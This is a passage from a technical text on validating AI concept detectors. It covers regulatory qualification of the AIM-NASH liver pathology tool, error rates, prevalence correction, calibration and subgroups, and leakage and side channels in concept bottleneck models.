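PathAI used the reference standard common in such trials. Two expert liver pathologists graded each slide, and a third broke ties. Other pathologists then graded the same slides individually. To pass, the tool had to agree with the expert panel about as well as these individuals did.

The measure of agreement was weighted kappa,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\, e_{ij}},$$

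where $o_{ij}$ is the share of slides with grade $i$ from the tool and grade $j$ from the panel, and $e_{ij}$ is the share that chance alone would produce. A disagreement of two grades counts twice as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. PathAI allowed the tool's kappa to be at most 0.1 below that of the individual pathologists, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference had to stay within this margin.

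PathAI first tested the software alone, in two rounds, on slides it had kept out of training. It then checked that pathologists could grade scanned images as well as they could grade glass slides. Next, it tested the tool without human review on 607 biopsies from three drug trials. Finally, it tested the full procedure, in which a pathologist reviews the tool's grades, in a study of 1,501 cases. The first two columns of figures below come from the final study, and the others come from the tests without review.

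| Feature | Tool and reviewer against panel (kappa) | Individual pathologists against panel (kappa) | Same grade after rescanning, same scanner | Same grade after rescanning, different sites | Same grade from two pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.677 | 0.674 | 93% | 86% | 70% |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 96% | 91% | 56% |
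| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 93% | 87% | 62% |

The tool passed on all four features and did clearly better than the individual pathologists on inflammation and ballooning. Still, a kappa of 0.419 is only moderate agreement. When the tool and the panel give different grades, either could be wrong, and this test can't show which.

Ballooning shows why the definition matters. PathAI also tested the coloured overlays that show pathologists where the tool has found each feature. Three pathologists examined 160 small areas of tissue per feature. Where at least one of them saw steatosis, all three did in 99% of cases, but for ballooning the figure was only 55%. One pathologist counted a group of cells as ballooned, but the other two and the tool did not. More training data can't settle this kind of disagreement, because the experts don't fully agree on what a ballooned cell is.

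The ballooning overlay missed its target as a result. Its success rate in marking the feature was 87%, but the lower bound of the confidence interval was 83%, below the 85% PathAI had required. EMA concluded that this study had formally failed but accepted the tool anyway, partly because the overlay is only an aid and pathologists were already known to find ballooning difficult.

One way to avoid relying on an uncertain panel is to compare the grades with patients' later outcomes. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* found that the tool's continuous scores predicted how long patients with advanced fibrosis went without disease progression. This supports the view that the networks measure something real about the liver. But the continuous scores are finer than the whole-number grades that EMA qualified, so the finding is only indirect evidence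 for the grades.

The last three columns of the table measure consistency. Given the same image file five times, the tool returned the same grade every time, as expected of a frozen network. When an operator scanned the same glass slide on three different days with one scanner, the grades matched 93% to 96% of the time. With scans from three sites, they matched 85% to 91% of the time. PathAI had wanted to show that this cross-site agreement was above 85%, but could do so with statistical confidence only for ballooning. The tool was still much more consistent than pairs of pathologists.

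### What the regulator accepted and on what conditions

The EMA opinion describes the types of network, the training data and the test results. PathAI also listed foreseeable problems, including unfamiliar artefacts, unusual stains and slides with very little tissue. This list is close to what Schmidt and Blatt ask developers to supply. EMA did not require an account of how the networks recognise a ballooned cell. It recommended qualification because PathAI had developed the tool adequately and because, within a defined context of use, the tool's grades were at least as consistent as those from manual reading.

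A context of use states the purpose, population, equipment and human supervision for which testers have validated a detector. For AIM-NASH, the purpose is to help decide who enters phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials and to assess the results. Laboratories should scan the slides with one model of scanner, the Aperio AT2. All three sites in the consistency test used that model and the grades still changed for up to 15% of slides, so nobody could assume that a different model would do as well.

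The validation population is narrower than "people with MASH". Trials mostly enrol patients with fairly advanced disease, so mild cases were rare in the final study, and fewer than 1% of the slides had no lobular inflammation. All the validation data came from the United States. PathAI agreed to monitor the rare grades, and EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any further validation.

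A pathologist must review every case, checking that the sample is usable, looking for signs of other diseases, and accepting or rejecting each grade. This review is looser than the human verification that, according to Duede, makes opacity stop mattering. Under the workflow that EMA accepted, a pathologist who differs from the tool by one grade accepts the tool's grade. Only a difference of two grades sends the slide to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's grade is final.

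In the final study, pathologists differed from the tool by one grade in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two grades in fewer than 2%. So the tool's grade nearly always stands, even when the pathologist would have chosen another. This matters because a one-grade difference can decide whether a patient enters a trial. The review also made little difference to measured accuracy, raising kappa from 0.416 to 0.419 for inflammation and from 0.636 to 0.653 for fibrosis. A reviewer can catch spoiled slides and gross errors, but the main reason to believe a particular grade is the tool's test record.

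One argument for the one-grade rule is that it stops individual pathologists from bringing back the inconsistency the tool is meant to reduce. The EMA saw a risk in having software grade most slides and people grade the rejected ones, and advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on how they handle the rejected slides.

The choice of grader can affect a trial's conclusion. PathAI used the tool, without human review, to regrade biopsies from several finished trials. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the tool's grades showed a statistically significant effect that the original pathologists' grades had not. In a trial of semaglutide, the lower doses looked less effective than they had under the original grades. EMA took some reassurance from the changes going in both directions, which suggests that the tool doesn't systematically favour drugs but doesn't show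 which set of grades was right.

The last condition is that the model stays locked, because test results apply only to the version tested. Qualification covers AIM-NASH in its current state, and a major change may require a new qualification. The lock allows some maintenance. PathAI changed the software slightly after the second round of testing without repeating that round, and later made three more revisions, all of which it classed as low-risk. EMA accepted this, but any company that uses the tool in a drug application must document every later change, including minor ones that might add up. EMA also wants continued monitoring, since a locked model can become less accurate if the slides it receives change.

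The US FDA has since qualified AIM-NASH too, announcing on 8 December 2025 that it was the first AI drug development tool the agency had qualified (FDA, 2025). The FDA was a little more cautious than EMA in describing the results. It said they showed that pathologists with the tool agree with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists do, and it holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the FDA's qualification covers enrolment in phase 2 and 3 trials and the assessment of results for accelerated approval.

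Neither decision makes AIM-NASH a test for patients in routine care. PathAI (2025), which now calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist, states that it is not for use in diagnosis. Even if a hospital had the right scanner and slides that looked just like those in the trials, it would see more patients with mild disease or other liver conditions, and the validation studies provide much less evidence about such patients.

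## Measuring the detector's errors and their effect on the decision

When a detector moves from a drug trial to an ordinary hospital, a smaller share of patients usually has the condition it detects. This alone can make its positive readings much less reliable, even if its error rates stay the same both for patients who have the condition and for those who don't.

### How often a positive reading is right

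Testers measure a yes-or-no detector's sensitivity, the share of cases with the concept that it marks positive, and its specificity, the share of cases without the concept that it marks negative. A useless detector can still have high accuracy. If 2% of eye scans show fluid in the retina, a detector that always outputs "no" is right on 98% of them but has a sensitivity of zero.

Suppose a clinic runs a fluid detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 scans. The table compares two levels of prevalence, the share of scans that show fluid.

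| | 50% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with fluid | 5,000 | 200 |
| Of these, positive readings | 4,750 | 190 |
| Scans without fluid | 5,000 | 9,800 |
| Of these, positive readings | 250 | 490 |
| All positive readings | 5,000 | 680 |
| Share of positive readings that are right | 95% | 28% |

At 2% prevalence there are 49 scans without fluid for each scan with it, so a 5% error rate in the large group produces more positives than a 95% success rate in the small one. With $q_1$ for sensitivity, $q_0$ for specificity and $\theta$ for prevalence, the share of positive readings that are right is

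$$\frac{q_1\theta}{q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)}.$$

Negative readings become more reliable as the concept gets rarer. At 2% prevalence, 9,310 of the 9,320 negative readings are right. The clinic could use this detector to decide which scans to look at first, but it would be wrong to treat someone based on a positive reading alone.

Real detectors show the same pattern. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies of programs that detect brain bleeds on CT scans. The commercial programs had an average sensitivity of 89.9% and specificity of 95.1%. Alhasan and colleagues calculated that a positive result would be right as little as 49.6% of the time in emergency departments where few patients have a bleed, and up to 89.1% of the time in high-risk trauma patients.

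A detector with soft readings has a different sensitivity and specificity for each cut between "no" and "yes". Lowering the cut catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the cut should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. For a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, they report that a 10% cut is often recommended for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a patient with cancer. If the readings are accurate probabilities, the usual cut at one half is appropriate only when a missed concept and a false alarm are equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine.

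### Estimating how common a concept is

At 2% prevalence, 6.8% of the readings in the example are positive. A hospital that simply counted positives would conclude that fluid is more than three times as common as it is. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, recovers the true figure. The share of positive readings $p$ consists of true and false positives:

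$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.068 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.018}{0.90} = 0.02.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same formula to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. They point out that raw counts are too high when the thing counted is rare and too low when it is common. If 90% of the scans showed fluid, the detector in the example would report it in only 86%. The formula corrects the total but can't identify which 490 of the 680 positive scans are false alarms.

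The formula works at any prevalence, so a hospital can use error rates measured elsewhere, provided that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. Suppose fluid is present in 2% of scans at two hospitals, but an older scanner at the second lowers specificity there from 95% to 93%. The detector then flags 8.8% of the second hospital's scans. If the analyst corrects this figure using the first hospital's specificity, the estimate is 4.2%, and fluid appears to be about twice as common at the second hospital as at the first.

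*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such mistakes grow as the detector gets worse, because the correction divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's J. In the example J is 0.9, so the division changes little. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, J is 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the numerator becomes ten points in the estimate. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, one grading model had a J of 0.09 on one language model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each group before comparing groups.

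### How precise the measured error rates are

A sensitivity of 95% is an estimate from a limited number of cases. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, explain that a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated tests, captures the true value 95% of the time. With the Wilson method, one of several such procedures for proportions, a detector that finds the fluid in 95 of 100 scans has an interval for sensitivity from 89% to 98%. If it finds the fluid in 380 of 400, the interval narrows to 92% to 97%. The width shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

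Only scans with fluid provide information about sensitivity. A random sample of 1,000 scans at 2% prevalence contains about 20 of them, and detecting 19 of 20 is compatible with a sensitivity from 76% to 99%. Testers can add more scans with fluid to get a better estimate. They then have to use the formula to calculate the share of positive results that are correct, because a test set where half the scans have fluid would give 95% for a detector whose share in the clinic is 28%.

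Imprecise error estimates also make it hard for a developer to choose between two detectors. According to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), papers in the field typically report improvements of about one percentage point, and the median classification test set has 500 images. A test set would need at least eight times as many images to show that a one-point gain in accuracy is real.

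A corrected prevalence is less certain than the raw count, because it includes the uncertainty of both error rates. Lee and colleagues use the approximate variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of scans in the survey, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of test cases without and with the concept. Suppose the clinic surveyed 10,000 scans, but the testers measured the error rates on only 100 cases of each kind. The 95% interval around the 2% estimate is then about 4.7 points in each direction, so fluid might be almost absent or present in nearly 7% of scans. If the testers had used 10,000 cases without fluid, and still only 100 with it, the margin would be 0.7 points. For a rare concept, nearly all the uncertainty about the error rates comes from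 specificity.

This problem affected a survey of antibodies in Santa Clara, California. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports that 1.5% of the tests were positive, with an interval from 1.11% to 1.97%. But the estimate of specificity came from only 371 samples, and after correction for the test's errors, all but one of the methods gave an interval for prevalence that included zero, which means the positives could all have been false.

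### Errors that never turned up in the test

If a detector makes no errors at all in a test, the natural estimate of its error rate is zero, which is almost certainly too low. Suppose the true error rate is 1%. The chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases is then $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A clean record on 300 cases is therefore good evidence against error rates above 1%, but not against lower ones. In general, the largest rate $e$ that is still plausible satisfies

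$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A single error raises the limit by more than half, to about 1.6% for 300 cases.

Even a longer record may be too short if the concept is rare. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a newborn who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The new test had given no positive results in 13,000 previous babies. If its false-positive rate was zero, the newborn certainly had the disorder. If the rate was 3 in 13,000, the rule of three's upper limit, the chance that she had it was 1.7%.

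Smith and colleagues narrowed this range by adding a prior judgement, based partly on talks with the test's developers, that the false-positive rate was around 1 in 1,000. Combined with the 13,000 clean results, this gave an expected false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder. Follow-up tests showed that she didn't. The method gives a usable estimate, but the estimate depends on the prior. People who can't follow how a network works have less to base a prior on than the developers of a biochemical test do.

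The rule of three shows the limits of testing concept detectors for the rare but serious errors that worried Humphreys. If a clinic wanted assurance that the fluid detector misses a large pool of fluid less than once in 10,000 such cases, testers would need 30,000 scans with large pools and no misses. Even if 2% of patients had pools that large, the testers would have to collect 1.5 million scans. The cases also have to be independent and typical of those the detector will meet. Ten scans of one eye provide much less evidence than scans of ten patients, and even a large number of scans from one machine is weak evidence of how well the detector will work on another.

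A tester who finds no misses in 300 cases can report that the miss rate could still be as high as 1%. If 1% is too high, the clinic needs another safeguard, such as a doctor who looks at every scan.

### Checking whether the probabilities are right

The exact value of a soft reading matters too. In the sparrow example, the chest reading of 0.4 contributed 0.8 points. If experts find stripes on 70% of the birds with that reading, the reading should have contributed 1.4 points.

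Sensitivity and specificity at a single cut don't reveal this kind of error, and neither does the AUC, which is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher reading than a random negative one. It depends only on the order of the readings, so it would stay the same if the detector divided them all by 100. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of the risk of heart disease and stroke with nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. With the usual cut at 20% risk, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the second 206, because the second overestimated risk.

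The paper describes several levels of checking, each stricter than the one before. The simplest compares the average reading with the share of positive cases. If the readings average 0.3 and experts find the concept in 20% of cases, the detector overstates it. To check whether the readings are too extreme, the tester next fits a logistic regression that predicts the expert's answer from the log-odds of the reading. The slope should be 1, and a lower slope means that high readings are too high and low ones too low. With a slope of 0.63, which the paper reports for a heart disease model tested in Innsbruck, and no overall bias, a reading of 0.9 would correspond to a probability of about 80%.

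A calibration curve is a more detailed check, which plots the observed share of positives against the detector's reading. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum for such a curve of 200 cases with the condition and 200 without. They describe as utopian the strictest standard of calibration, which requires correct probabilities for every possible combination of inputs.

Machine-learning papers often reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the readings into bins, takes the gap between the average reading and the observed share in each bin, and averages the gaps. The result depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half the photographs get a reading of 0.4 and 60% of them are striped, while the other half get 0.6 and 40% of them are striped. With two bins the error is 0.2, but with one bin the average reading and the observed share are both 0.5,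 so the error is zero. For this reason *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), which checks the calibration of concept readings separately from that of the final prediction, uses a measure without bins. It orders the cases by reading, adds up the differences between reading and outcome, and tracks how far the running total drifts.

Replacing each reading with the probability the tester observed for it can correct consistent miscalibration, but only at the prevalence where the tester measured that probability. For example, when the fluid detector gives a positive reading, the chance that fluid is present is 95% in the table's first column and 28% in its second.

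### Why subgroups need their own figures

Suppose the fluid detector found 380 of 400 cases, or 95%, and 40 of those 400 patients also had cataracts, which blur the scan. It might have found 31 of the 40 cases in patients with cataracts (78%) and 349 of the 360 cases in the others (97%), so the overall rate would not be accurate for either group. Calibration errors can also cancel out in the overall average when readings are too high for one group and too low for another.

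Subgroups also have fewer cases. The interval for 31 out of 40 runs from 62% to 88%, so the tester would know that the detector does worse on cataracts but not by how much. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* checked a hospital model's calibration separately by race, gender, hospital, type of hospital and who paid for the care. It corrected its statistical tests for the number of comparisons, because with enough groups, some will look worse by chance.

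The concept itself can also have subgroups. In the data that Alhasan and colleagues pooled, the research programs found 90.9% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 74.9% of epidural bleeds, which lie just under the skull. Someone who saw only the overall sensitivity of 89.0% would miss this weakness. The estimate for epidural bleeds is uncertain, with an interval from 59% to 91%.

### From wrong readings to wrong answers

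These figures each describe one concept, but the decision rule uses several. If five readings are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right in $0.95^5$ of cases, or 77%. Almost a quarter of decisions would then use at least one wrong reading.

Errors in the same image are often correlated. A blurred photograph makes every concept harder to detect. Saralajew and colleagues point out another cause: standard concept bottleneck models compute all their readings from one shared set of internal features, so several concepts can switch on together. A detector that mistakes a Savannah sparrow for a Le Conte's sparrow may report several Le Conte's traits at once. A birdwatcher who looked only at the readings would see nothing odd, because they would be consistent with each other.

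If the five readings always go wrong together, all five are right 95% of the time, compared with 77% if their errors are independent. This helps a rule that needs every reading to be right, but it hurts a majority rule, which gives a wrong answer only when at least three readings are wrong. That happens in about 0.1% of cases when errors are independent and in 5% when they always coincide, the same error rate as a single reading. A tester who knows only the accuracy of each concept can't tell how often the errors coincide.

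Some wrong readings leave the answer unchanged, as the throat reading did in the sparrow example. For a rule with six yes-or-no concepts, a tester can list all 64 combinations and mark each single error that would change the answer. The concepts whose errors are marked most often need the strictest error limits.

With a longer list of concepts, running the rule twice on each test case is easier, once with the detector's readings and once with the reference labels. The cases where the two answers differ show how the detector's errors affect the decision, including any effect of correlation between those errors.

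### Five wrong readings per bird

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, made this comparison on the CUB bird photographs. They jointly trained a detector for the 112 concepts and a linear rule for the 200 species, and repeated the training five times from different random starting points. On average over the five models:

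| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept readings that matched the labels | 95.7% |
| Species right, using the detector's readings | 70.7% |
| Species right, using the labelled concepts | 99.5% |

An agreement of 95.7% over 112 concepts means about five wrong readings per photograph. If the errors were independent, fewer than 1% of photographs would have all their readings right. The rule still names the species correctly in 70.7% of cases, so either many of the errors don't change its answer, or they cluster in some of the photographs. It is wrong in as many as 29% of cases because similar species differ in only a few concepts, so a few wrong readings can make one bird's list look like another's.

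The 95.7% also overstates the detectors' performance, because most of the 112 concepts are absent from most birds and each correct "no" raises the figure. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also report a balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, of 91%. For a concept present in a fifth of the photographs, a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 99% would produce both figures. They found no unreliable concepts among the 112, but their main criterion was lenient. A concept counted as unreliable if its balanced accuracy was below 60% (guessing gives 50%) or if a statistical test could not distinguish it from chance.

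The rule reached 99.5% accuracy using CUB's species-level concept labels, which it can treat almost as a code for the species' name. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original annotations of individual photographs, the best reached only 37.5% accuracy. Those annotations are noisy, so better ones would probably allow a higher score. The experiment with species-level labels therefore shows that small concept errors can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, but not that perfect detection of what each photograph shows would raise it to 99.5%.

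### Using disagreement to find doubtful readings

An average error rate doesn't tell a user which of today's readings are wrong. Since Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez had five detectors for the same concepts, they could look for readings on which the detectors disagreed. Their measure uses entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero for a reading of 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 at 0.5. If $p_1,\dots,p_5$ are the five readings for a concept and $\bar p$ is their average, the disagreement is

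$$H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} H(p_m).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual detectors. If all five detectors give 0.5, perhaps because the photograph is unclear, the two terms are equal and the disagreement is zero. If some give values near 1 and others give values near 0, the first term is large and the second is small, so the disagreement is large.

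For a test photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, a black bird, all five detectors gave readings near 1 for black plumage. For grey legs they gave 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. These readings average 0.52, so the total uncertainty is 0.69. Subtracting the detectors' own uncertainty, which averages 0.22, leaves a disagreement of 0.47. The average disagreement over all readings was 0.033.

The model called the bird a Shiny Cowbird, another dark species. To measure how much the leg readings contributed to the disagreement about the species, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez replaced all five with their average and recalculated the disagreement. It fell by 0.18, one of the largest effects of any single concept in the experiment. They blame the wrong answer on the leg reading, but this calculation shows only that the reading made the prediction unstable. The detectors also disagreed about the bill's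 shape, and the paper does not report what the model would have answered with the correct leg colour.

Across the test photographs, predictions with more disagreement about the species were more often wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and being right was −0.46, which is strong enough to help a user decide what to check first. With the ani, the user would do better to check the legs than the plumage. Averaging the five detectors' predictions also raised species accuracy from 70.7% to 77.6%, but this requires training and running five networks.

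Agreement among the five detectors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they learned from the same photographs and labels. If they all learned from those labels to infer leg colour from the rest of the bird, they could agree on a leg colour even when the photograph doesn't show the legs.

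## Checking that the detector reports only its concept

A concept detector's "brown wings" reading may be right every time a tester checks it and still vary slightly with something else, such as the species. Similarly, a thermometer whose reading also shifts with air pressure can pass a calibration done in one afternoon, because the pressure hardly changes in that time, and then give the wrong temperature on a mountain. The fault matters more in a detector, because the decision rule can learn to use the extra information.

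Suppose a model has to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows, and every bird in the photographs has brown wings. The detector gives each Savannah sparrow a reading of 0.83 and each Le Conte's sparrow 0.81. Both count as "yes", so the detector's accuracy is 100%. But a rule that computes

$$1000 \times \text{reading} - 820$$

gets +10 for every Savannah sparrow and −10 for every Le Conte's, and so names each bird correctly. A birdwatcher who asked for the reason would learn that the bird is a Savannah sparrow because of its brown wings, which the other species has too.

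A weight of 1,000 would look odd to anyone who read the rule. But if the readings for all 112 concepts shifted by 0.02 between the species, weights of about 9 would have the same effect, and no single weight would stand out.

### Two kinds of leakage

Even a perfect reading gives some information about the species. If striped chests are more common among Savannah sparrows, knowing that a bird has one makes it easier to guess its species. Only information beyond this counts as leakage, so a tester needs a way to measure both amounts.

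The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A).$$

Here $H(B)$ is the entropy of $B$, and $H(B \mid A)$ is the average entropy of $B$ that remains once $A$ is known. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy of a choice between two equally common species is one bit.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ for the detector's reading and $Y$ for the final label. The label leaks when the reading carries more information about it than the true concept does:

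$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y).$$

Concepts leak into each other when two readings carry more information about one another than the true concepts do:

$$I(\hat C_i;\hat C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).$$

In the sparrow example, brown wings carry no information about the species, because every bird has them, but the "brown wings" reading carries one full bit. Leakage between concepts would occur if the "striped chest" reading rose slightly whenever the throat was white, even though the two traits were unrelated in these birds. Such leakage can make a model more accurate, because the rule can use the chest reading to partly correct for a wrong throat reading. But it also makes the weight on "striped chest" partly a weight on the throat.

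### The first evidence

Two papers from 2021 showed that this happens in practice. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues retrained the knee x-ray models of Koh and colleagues with only one of the ten concepts at a time. A single concept is a poor guide to the severity of arthritis, so the error should have risen sharply. The table shows the typical error in the grade with one of the concepts and with all ten.

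| Concepts in the model | Joint training | Sequential training | Independent training | Rule given the true concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the model with one concept did nearly as well as the model with ten, and far better than is possible from the true value of that concept alone. Its one reading must therefore have carried much other information about the knee. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only way to produce models that work as intended.

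However, training the detector without the final labels does not remove the extra information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a detector for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so the right answer was always "no". They then froze the detector and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the detector's two output probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

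A probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Images that all get a "no" still lie at different distances from it, depending on the shape of the digit. So any soft reading carries some information about the whole image, even if nobody intended it to.

Mahinpei and colleagues also measured how much the readings revealed about concepts other than their own. They generated three unrelated numbers for each example, used "is positive" as the concept for each, and jointly trained a model to decide whether at least two were positive. They then tried to predict each concept from the readings for the other two. Since the concepts were unrelated, the AUC should have been 0.5, no better than guessing, but it was above 0.6 in every case. When they left one concept off the list, the two remaining readings each predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about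 0.75. With this extra information, the model almost always ranked the examples correctly (AUC 0.999), while a network that received the true values of the two listed concepts reached only 0.875.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned the two definitions into scores. The concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat C_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right),$$

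which runs from 0 to 1. The "brown wings" reading in the sparrow example would score 1. The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts, and a tester averages both over the whole list. Testers need concept labels for the test images to calculate them.

The leakage scores can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, the first with ten times as much weight on the concept labels as the second. Both got every concept and every final answer right. When they replaced the detectors' readings with the true labels, the first model's rule worked as well as a rule trained on true labels. The second model's rule was 67 percentage points less accurate, because it relied on information that the true labels don't contain. The second model also had clearly higher leakage scores. Across eight test settings,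 the correlation between the concepts-task score and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is useful as a warning but predicts the drop only roughly.

Parisini and colleagues used the leakage scores to look for causes. Leakage rose when training put little weight on the concept labels, and when the model passed on raw scores instead of probabilities. It also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the rule was linear but the true relation between concepts and label was not. This last result is the most awkward for the case for readable models, because if the rule is too simple for the task, training can move the missing complexity into the detector, where nobody can read it. A developer who simplifies the rule should measure leakage again.

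A low score doesn't prove that a detector is sound, because the score depends on the reference labels. With CUB's species-level labels, a detector that only recognised the species and looked up that species' traits would score zero, because its yes-or-no readings would carry no more information about the species than the labels do.

### Side channels

The scores also miss a side channel, a path by which information about the input reaches the decision rule without passing through the named concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the scores for four types of concept model. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage of the label, and an ECBM scored 0.002. The ECBM appeared to leak almost nothing because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

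Developers often add side channels on purpose. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid models, in which the detector outputs some extra, unnamed numbers along with the named readings, and the rule uses both. The extra numbers make up for an incomplete list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and worth keeping for accuracy, but also treats these side channels as a direct route for leakage.

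Another popular design, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers removed up to 90% of the bird concepts from such a model and its accuracy stayed essentially the same. Most of that accuracy can't have depended on the model's particular concepts.

Side channels are easier to find than leakage inside a reading. A tester can list every number the rule receives and check that each one represents a named concept. If the design is unclear, the tester can hold all the readings fixed and change the photograph. Any change in the final prediction must then have come through a side channel.

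### Whether the detector uses the right part of the image

A detector could have no leakage or side channel and still infer the colour of a bird's tail from its head. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) develops three tests for this. They check whether changes outside a concept's local region affect the detector's reading. The paper defines this region as the smallest part of an image that determines whether the concept is present.

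One test alters the image outside the region, searching for the alteration that moves the reading the most. Raman and colleagues tried it on drawings of squares and triangles, where the shape in one place gave no clue to the shape in another. Every detector identified the shapes perfectly, but the alterations found by the search moved the readings by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for the detectors with seven layers. The search can produce images that no camera would, so this result describes the worst case.

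A milder test uses only real examples. For each image, the tester finds others in which the concept has the same value but different surroundings or features, and records the largest difference in the detector's reading. Detectors did better on this test when they had trained on more varied combinations of concepts. If red fruit in the training data is always round, a detector cannot learn whether "red fruit" refers to redness or roundness.

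The remaining test covers part of the image. Covering the tail should change the "tail colour" reading a lot, but covering the head should not change it. The table shows how much the readings of ordinary concept bottleneck models change on average.

| Images | Change after covering the relevant part | Change after covering an unrelated part |
|---|---|---|
| Squares and triangles | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Everyday objects | 0.14 | 0.10 |
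| Birds (CUB) | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The detector for squares and triangles passed this test easily, although it was one of those that failed the worst-case search. The bird detector failed, since it made almost no difference which part was covered. It still reported the same tail colour when the tail was blacked out, presumably inferring it from the rest of the bird.

This fits the finding of Saralajew and colleagues that detectors trained on species labels often rely on the head. Margeloiu and colleagues had seen signs of the same problem in heat maps of the pixels that most affected each reading. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, even for independently trained models. They warned that such maps may not be reliable for this purpose. The covering test is stronger evidence because it changes the image and measures the effect, though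 a photograph with a black patch is itself unusual. Neither check applies to a concept such as overall size, which involves the whole bird.

### Exchanging detectors and rules

If a detector and a rule have developed a private code, like 0.83 for Savannah sparrows and 0.81 for Le Conte's, the code should fail when the detector works with a different rule. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez made this into a test:

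1. Train several models on the same list of concepts, each from a different random starting point.
2. Measure each model's accuracy with its own detector and rule (the matched accuracy).
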